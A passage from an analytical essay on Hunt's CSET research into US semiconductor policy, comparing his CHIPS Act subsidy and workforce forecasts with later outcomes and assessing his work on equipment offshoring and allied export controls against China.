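Lincicome thought chip companies could pay for their own fabs. Forecasters already expected about $80 billion of private investment in American chipmaking through 2024, and firms that considered Taiwan too dangerous were free to build elsewhere. Subsidised fabs would open in 2025 at the earliest and couldn't replace Taiwan's output after an invasion, which he called a remote risk. He feared that subsidies would leave American firms bloated and dependent on federal help, worsen a coming glut of chips and start trade disputes.

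On private investment, Hunt answered that none of the plants under construction, apart from a few small research facilities, would be able to make leading-edge processors or DRAM when they opened. This is compatible with Lincicome's evidence, because TSMC's first Arizona fab could be the most advanced in the country, as Lincicome wrote, and still be behind the newest ones in Taiwan. Hunt's answer on the glut is weaker. He wrote that subsidies influence where chipmakers build but not how much. But a company that receives $5 billion towards a $24 billion fab has some reason to build more than it otherwise would.

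It is still hard to say how much the subsidies changed. In the Mercatus Center's *Does America Need an Industrial Policy for Semiconductors?*, Lincicome later pointed out that companies had announced many of their fabs before the programme began. But the companies may have been counting on the money. In 2021, Intel threatened to drop its new fabs if Congress didn't pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), economists found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill.

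In March 2022 CSET sent the Commerce Department a comment on how to design the programme. It contains the same three priorities and workforce forecast as Hunt's reports, along with advice on advanced packaging and a proposal to lift green card caps for chip workers with graduate degrees. CSET named no individual author.

### Where the money went

Congress provided the $39 billion in August 2022, and Commerce announced the first final award in September 2024. By the end of January 2025, it had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion. The Congressional Research Service's breakdown is close to Hunt's.

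| Type of chip | Hunt's plan (share of $37 billion) | Awards (share of $30.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | At least 62% | 59% |
| Advanced memory | 14–27% | 20% |
| Older chips | 11–24% | 10% |

The categories differ slightly, since the awards for older chips also cover current-generation ones and aren't limited to logic. Neither the match nor Hunt's later job advising the CHIPS office is evidence that he influenced the awards. Congress had told Commerce to consider national security and gaps in domestic supply, and leading-edge fabs are by far the most expensive to build, so anyone working from those facts might have arrived at a similar split.

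The division between companies was less like Hunt's.

| Company | Hunt's plan | Final award | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | One logic fab | $7.86 billion | Government has exchanged the funding for shares |
| TSMC | Two logic fabs | $6.6 billion | Company has increased its planned investment |
| Samsung | One logic fab | $4.745 billion | No public change to the award or investment |
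| Micron | Possibly one DRAM fab | Over $6.1 billion | Award is $275 million larger |

According to ThePrint, Commerce first planned to give Intel $8.5 billion. Reuters' *US finalizes up to $6.75 billion in chips awards* (2024) reports that Samsung's final award was about $1.7 billion less than its preliminary one. Even after its award was cut, Intel received 41% of the money for the three logic companies. Under Hunt's plan, it would have received about a quarter and TSMC about half.

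TSMC's award supports three fabs in Phoenix, according to NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the programme. The award comes to $2.2 billion per fab, less than half of what Hunt had expected. It covers about 10% of TSMC's original $65 billion investment, while Hunt had allowed about 20%. But Hunt's budget didn't include the 25% tax credit, later raised to 35%, that Congress created for building and equipping fabs. With the credit, total federal support was probably well above his estimate.

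Intel's agreement has changed the most. In August 2025 the government negotiated a 9.9% stake in the company for $8.9 billion, including separate funding for secure military chips. *Semiconductors* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that Commerce had also removed the milestones Intel hadn't yet reached. Intel's projects now count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Hunt wanted subsidies to buy a particular amount of leading-edge capacity, but this agreement no longer ties the money to that. Intel's plans have also been unsteady. James wrote in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026) that the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

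Progress has been slower than in Hunt's scenario, where every fab was producing by 2025. Samsung and TSMC both postponed fabs before agreeing on terms with Commerce, and TSMC cited uncertainty about its subsidy as one reason. Micron has moved the opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030. According to GAO, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of its direct funding. As of April 2026, companies had met every binding deadline, although some were behind their own schedules.

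### Testing the workforce forecast

TSMC's first Arizona fab was an early sign that Hunt was right about foreign expertise. In July 2023 the company delayed production by a year because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It planned to bring some from Taiwan, and local construction unions objected. They settled in December 2023, when TSMC reportedly agreed to support training and the unions accepted that some specialists might come from abroad. But Hunt's 27,000 jobs were for people who work in finished fabs, so the shortage of installers doesn't directly test that number.

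Later forecasts are much larger, mainly because they cover more.

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt, 2022 | 27,000 | Jobs inside eight hypothetical fabs |
| Commerce, November 2024 | Over 125,000 | Jobs expected from all the programme's announcements across 20 states |
| McKinsey and partners, 2026 | 189,000 | Extra workers the US chip industry will need from 2026 to 2030 |
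| McKinsey and partners, 2026 | 127,000–157,000 | Workers the industry will lack by 2030 if training stays at its current level |

The Commerce figure comes from NIST (2024). The McKinsey figures come from an analysis with the SEMI Foundation, an industry charity, and the National Science Foundation, reported in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *157,000 workers short* (2026). Hunt's estimate is about a seventh of the 189,000, but the two aren't directly comparable. He left out chip design, packaging and every fab beyond his eight. He also estimated how many jobs the fabs would create, whereas a forecast of a shortage has to subtract the workers that American colleges would supply.

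A later CSET study, *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), found 3,441 relevant job postings between January 2023 and April 2025. That total is very close to Hunt's 3,552 foreign workers but doesn't confirm his figure, because it counts advertisements at 31 companies for workers of any nationality.

Karsten and Koslosky also found that scientists and engineers make up 39% of the American fabrication workforce, close to the share of about 36% for engineers and software developers in Hunt's data. Hunt worried that he had counted too few skilled jobs, but any undercount therefore makes little difference for the average fab, though it could still matter at the leading edge. Companies also told the Commerce Department in 2023 that engineers new to the industry need one or two years of extra training, which supports Hunt's emphasis on experienced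 staff. Like Hunt, Karsten and Koslosky recommended wider immigration pathways.

A proper test would count the employees and visa holders at each new fab once it is fully running. Job postings can't yet replace that count, because TSMC and Samsung, which were to run three of Hunt's four advanced logic fabs, had advertised few manufacturing jobs by April 2025.

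## Export controls, government service and later evidence, 2022 to 2026

In 2021, Lisa Porter warned the House subcommittee that export controls often backfire. Hunt said little in his testimony about their effect on American equipment makers. He took up part of that problem in spring 2022 in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, which he wrote with Andre Barbe, a consultant at the World Bank. They examined whether these companies were moving production abroad and whether export controls might lead them to move more.

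Where equipment is made matters because an ordinary export control applies to goods that leave the country. China had become the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment, so a company that could no longer supply China from California would have an obvious reason to do so from Singapore. If enough production moved, the United States would lose leverage over China and depend more on other countries for the machines in its own fabs.

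### Where American firms build their machines

Barbe and Hunt began with the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In theirs, Applied Materials and KLA, the largest and third-largest American equipment makers, list the floor area of each major property. According to the CSET brief, the overseas share of this space rose from 13% in 2005 to 40% in 2020 at Applied Materials, and from 0% to 67% at KLA. Lam Research, the second largest, doesn't publish these figures.

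Floor space is a rough guide to production. A large assembly hall and a small, busy one can produce the same number of machines. The overseas share of floor space also rises when a company gives up buildings at home. If a firm with 600,000 square feet in the United States and 400,000 abroad sells 200,000 of its American space, its overseas share rises from 40% to 50% even though it added no space abroad. The companies also identified which buildings were factories only in some years. Barbe and Hunt excluded other buildings in those years but couldn't in the others, which makes the years harder to compare.

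Still, the companies' own remarks support the same conclusion. Applied Materials said about half of its equipment production was in Singapore, though it didn't explain whether it was counting sales or something else. KLA's finance chief told investors in 2020 that "most of our products are manufactured and assembled outside of the United States", and said this was why new American rules on military users would not affect most of its business.

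The trade data look less dramatic. Barbe and Hunt used the United Nations' COMTRADE database, which assigns each export to the country where the product was made, regardless of where the company is headquartered. They added up exports under three product codes, which cover chipmaking machines, instruments for measuring chips and optical inspection tools. Most exports between 2016 and 2020 still came from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and the United States tied with Japan for first place in 2020. Singapore's exports grew, but the share of world exports from countries like it hadn't changed.

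Export data leave out domestic sales. A machine that Applied Materials builds in Texas and sells to an American fab never appears, so the figures understate production in the United States and Japan, which both have their own chipmakers. The three codes also omit some equipment, and a new factory can take years to affect exports. Trade statistics also record a machine's full value, so one assembled in Singapore largely from American parts counts entirely as Singapore's. The authors don't discuss this last problem.

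The two measures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. The floor-space figures start in 2005, and Applied Materials opened its Singapore plant in 2010, so much of the move could have happened before the trade series began. The trade data also include Dutch firms, and industry experts who reviewed the brief said those firms had moved very little production abroad.

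### Why they went abroad

Export controls probably did not cause most of this, since Washington did little to restrict equipment sales to China before 2019. Barbe and Hunt looked for other reasons in the public statements of the four largest American firms, and the brief's appendix covers them site by site.

| Company | Overseas site | Main reason, stated or apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Singapore | Nearby customers and suppliers, good infrastructure, government support |
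| Applied Materials | Israel | Purchase of two Israeli companies in the mid-1990s |
| Lam Research | Austria | Purchase of a local company in 2008 |
| Lam Research | South Korea | Government support |
| Lam Research | Malaysia | Skilled workers and infrastructure |
| KLA | Israel | Skilled workers |
| KLA | Singapore | Nearby customers |
| Teradyne | Japan | Experienced engineers, whom it kept by rebuilding after an earthquake |

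All four companies had bought at least one foreign firm and then kept investing in that firm's location. Being close to customers matters because the machines are often very large and expensive to ship.

None of the four firms had publicly given trade restrictions as a reason, though the authors cautioned that such statements are self-serving and that a company might not admit to avoiding the rules. There had also been few rules to avoid. In 2018 companies filed only seven licence applications to send chipmaking equipment to China, and the government approved all of them. Even after Commerce put SMIC on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in December 2020, the department planned to refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. The firms' mild reaction to these controls is therefore poor evidence of how they would react to severe ones.

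Barbe and Hunt thought stricter unilateral controls could plausibly speed up the move of production overseas. They wrote that the three largest firms had all said on investor calls that they could shift production for blacklisted Chinese chipmakers to overseas factories. The remarks in their endnotes are vaguer. Lam's finance chief said the company could move things over time "if we needed to or chose to". The head of Applied Materials described making the same products in Singapore and Austin as protection against disruptions such as COVID-19, and KLA's chief executive talked about customers, supplies and staffing. These quotations show that the firms could move production, but not that they planned to do so to escape controls.

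The technology news site The Register went further, in an article that CSET excerpted on its website. It said the brief's central argument was that sanctions might already be driving production offshore and failing as a result, although Barbe and Hunt had concluded that it was too early to tell.

### The case for a small group of allies

Barbe and Hunt objected that an ordinary unilateral control usually won't stop an American company from shipping machines to China from a factory in another country. The government can close this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. It had already used the rule to stop foreign chipmakers from supplying the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. But the rule gives manufacturers outside the United States a reason to design American technology out of their products, because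 it doesn't cover machines that contain none. Barbe and Hunt expected the rule to work in the short run but weaken the American position over the long run.

If Japan and the Netherlands impose the same limits, an American firm has less to gain by leaving, and its main foreign rivals can't take the business it gives up. Countries already had a forum for agreeing such limits, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia. Barbe and Hunt considered it too slow and sometimes unable to act, so they wanted a smaller regime for chipmaking equipment and other advanced technologies. Two of Hunt's CSET colleagues, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, were arguing more broadly for a new regime among democracies. Weinstein thought the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had created an opening for one (CSET, 2022).

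A smaller regime of only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would share one of the weaknesses the brief identifies in Wassenaar, which is that some equipment makers have factories in non-member countries such as Malaysia, where Lam had built its largest plant. Lam could still ship from there unless Malaysia cooperated or the United States applied its rules abroad. Applying those rules alongside allies would probably cause less harm than applying them alone, since a Japanese or Dutch firm would gain little by removing American parts if its own government also blocked the sale. The brief doesn't analyze this combination of allied controls and American rules applied abroad, though it seems the most practical version of what its authors wanted.

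They also hoped to make the United States a better place to build equipment. They urged Congress to fund the CHIPS Act because new American fabs would bring customers closer to equipment makers. They recommended tax credits for equipment makers and an exemption from green card caps for people with doctorates in certain scientific and technical fields. Their evidence supports the green card exemption more than the tax credits. Explaining why KLA chose Israel, its founder, Ken Levy, said the company could have had much better tax deals elsewhere, but the people in Israel were far better. In August 2022, Congress created a tax credit that covers equipment factories as well as fabs. Coverage collected by CSET pointed out that Congress had dropped a provision that would have eased high-skilled immigration.

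### From CSET to the Commerce Department

The most recent report on CSET's list of Hunt's work is *Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage*, a primer from June or July 2022. His CSET colleague Owen Daniels appears to be the co-author, since the same press round-up credits Daniels and Hunt with a report on the subject, though it doesn't give the title. The primer contains little new research. CSET introduces it as a summary of findings from across the centre's work, organised around two aims: working with allies to keep advanced equipment out of China, and bringing chip production back to the United States.

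Hunt then went on leave from CSET to become a Special Advisor for Policy at the Commerce Department, according to an older CSET staff note. The job was in the department's CHIPS Office, according to CSET's current biography of Hunt. CSET calls the arrangement an Interdepartmental Personnel Act agreement, presumably meaning the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and other organisations lend staff to the federal government.

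The public record gives no start or end date for Hunt's post at Commerce. The post probably began after the CHIPS and Science Act passed in August 2022, because press coverage of the law still called Hunt a CSET research analyst. By July 2026, CSET's biography described the post in the past tense. The public record also doesn't name a later employer or describe Hunt's work at Commerce.

The post was not an export-control role. The CHIPS Office carries out the $39 billion subsidy programme, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints Bill Frauenhofer as Director of CHIPS Program* (2025). A different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, writes and enforces export rules. Nothing on record connects Hunt with the controls that the bureau issued in October 2022, which went against the advice in *Preserving the Chokepoints*.

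### Washington acts first

In July 2022 it still looked as though the United States might wait for its allies. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had already stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China. American officials were asking the Dutch to restrict the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines too, and were lobbying Japan, where Nikon makes them. According to CSET's newsletter, DUV machines can make chips as advanced as 7 nanometres, more than enough for advanced AI. The Dutch prime minister was resisting efforts to close off trade with China.

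On 7 October the United States went ahead with new export controls on its own. According to *Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the rules were meant to cut China off from advanced AI chips, American software for designing high-end chips, and American-made chipmaking equipment that had no foreign alternative. The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese fabs, even if the goods involved were foreign. That made it harder to get round the controls by shipping from an overseas factory.

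Japan introduced its own equipment controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed that September with licence requirements for the more advanced DUV machines. Within a year, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had something like the arrangement Barbe and Hunt had wanted, although each country wrote its own rules and they did not set up a formal regime.

This sequence fits poorly with the brief's treatment of unilateral and multilateral controls as alternatives, because Washington may have used unilateral controls to get multilateral ones. A government that has already accepted losses for its own companies can argue more convincingly that its allies should do the same, and the Dutch had been reluctant before October. But talks were under way well before the American rules, and the allies might have agreed anyway. For most of a year, American firms faced restrictions that their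 Japanese and Dutch competitors didn't.

Repeating the floor-space calculation with the companies' 2025 filings might show a further rise in the share, but that alone wouldn't be strong evidence that the controls led American firms to move more production abroad, because the share had been climbing for years before 2022. A company moving production of the particular products that the October rules covered would be better evidence.

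### China's equipment makers since the controls

The strongest evidence that controls work comes from lithography, which was still the Chinese equipment firms' main weakness in CSET's figures for 2024. Around the end of 2023, War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reported that Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, hoped to unveil a machine for 28-nanometre chips soon. Imported DUV machines could already make 7-nanometre chips by then. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips are therefore evidence of what older foreign machines can do, and they don't show that China can replace those machines.

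Lithography was difficult for China long before 2022, so the October rules are not solely responsible. The most important restriction, on EUV machines, was also a Dutch decision about a Dutch product. American pressure helped bring it about, but an American ban on American-made tools could not have had the same effect. This supports Hunt's emphasis on allies more clearly than anything in the offshoring data.

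For other tools, there is a good case that controls have helped China's suppliers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* contends that unusually broad, unilateral American restrictions have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American equipment, because Chinese buyers no longer trust American companies to keep supplying them. CSIS calls this "design-out". Barbe and Hunt had raised the same idea about the foreign direct product rule, but CSIS is mainly concerned with Chinese fabs replacing whole American machines.

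Sales at Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Chinese maker of etching tools that competes with Lam, fit this account. They rose 41% in the third quarter of 2023 compared with 2022, according to War on the Rocks. But one company's sales aren't enough to separate the effect of controls from that of Chinese subsidies or a general boom in fab building. AMEC was also a capable firm that could make some etching tools for 5-nanometre production and had sent machines to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron. Hunt, Khan and Peterson had argued in 2021 that toolmakers improve by working with fabs. AMEC could do that with some of the best fabs in the world, including American ones, so controls on Chinese fabs could only partly isolate it.

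An allied regime would deal with only some of the harm that CSIS describes. It would stop Chinese fabs from switching from American to Japanese or Dutch tools, but it would also give them even more reason to develop Chinese tools, since they would have no other source. Barbe and Hunt were writing about keeping production in the United States and didn't weigh this drawback, which is closer to what Porter had warned about.

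That drawback is probably greatest for the simpler tools, such as those for etching and deposition. CSET's figures on Chinese gains in these tools start in 2019, three years before the October rules, so they can't show how much the controls added to those gains. Even so, broad controls on the simpler tools look like a worse trade-off than the narrow controls on lithography machines and their parts that Hunt and his co-authors recommended in 2021.
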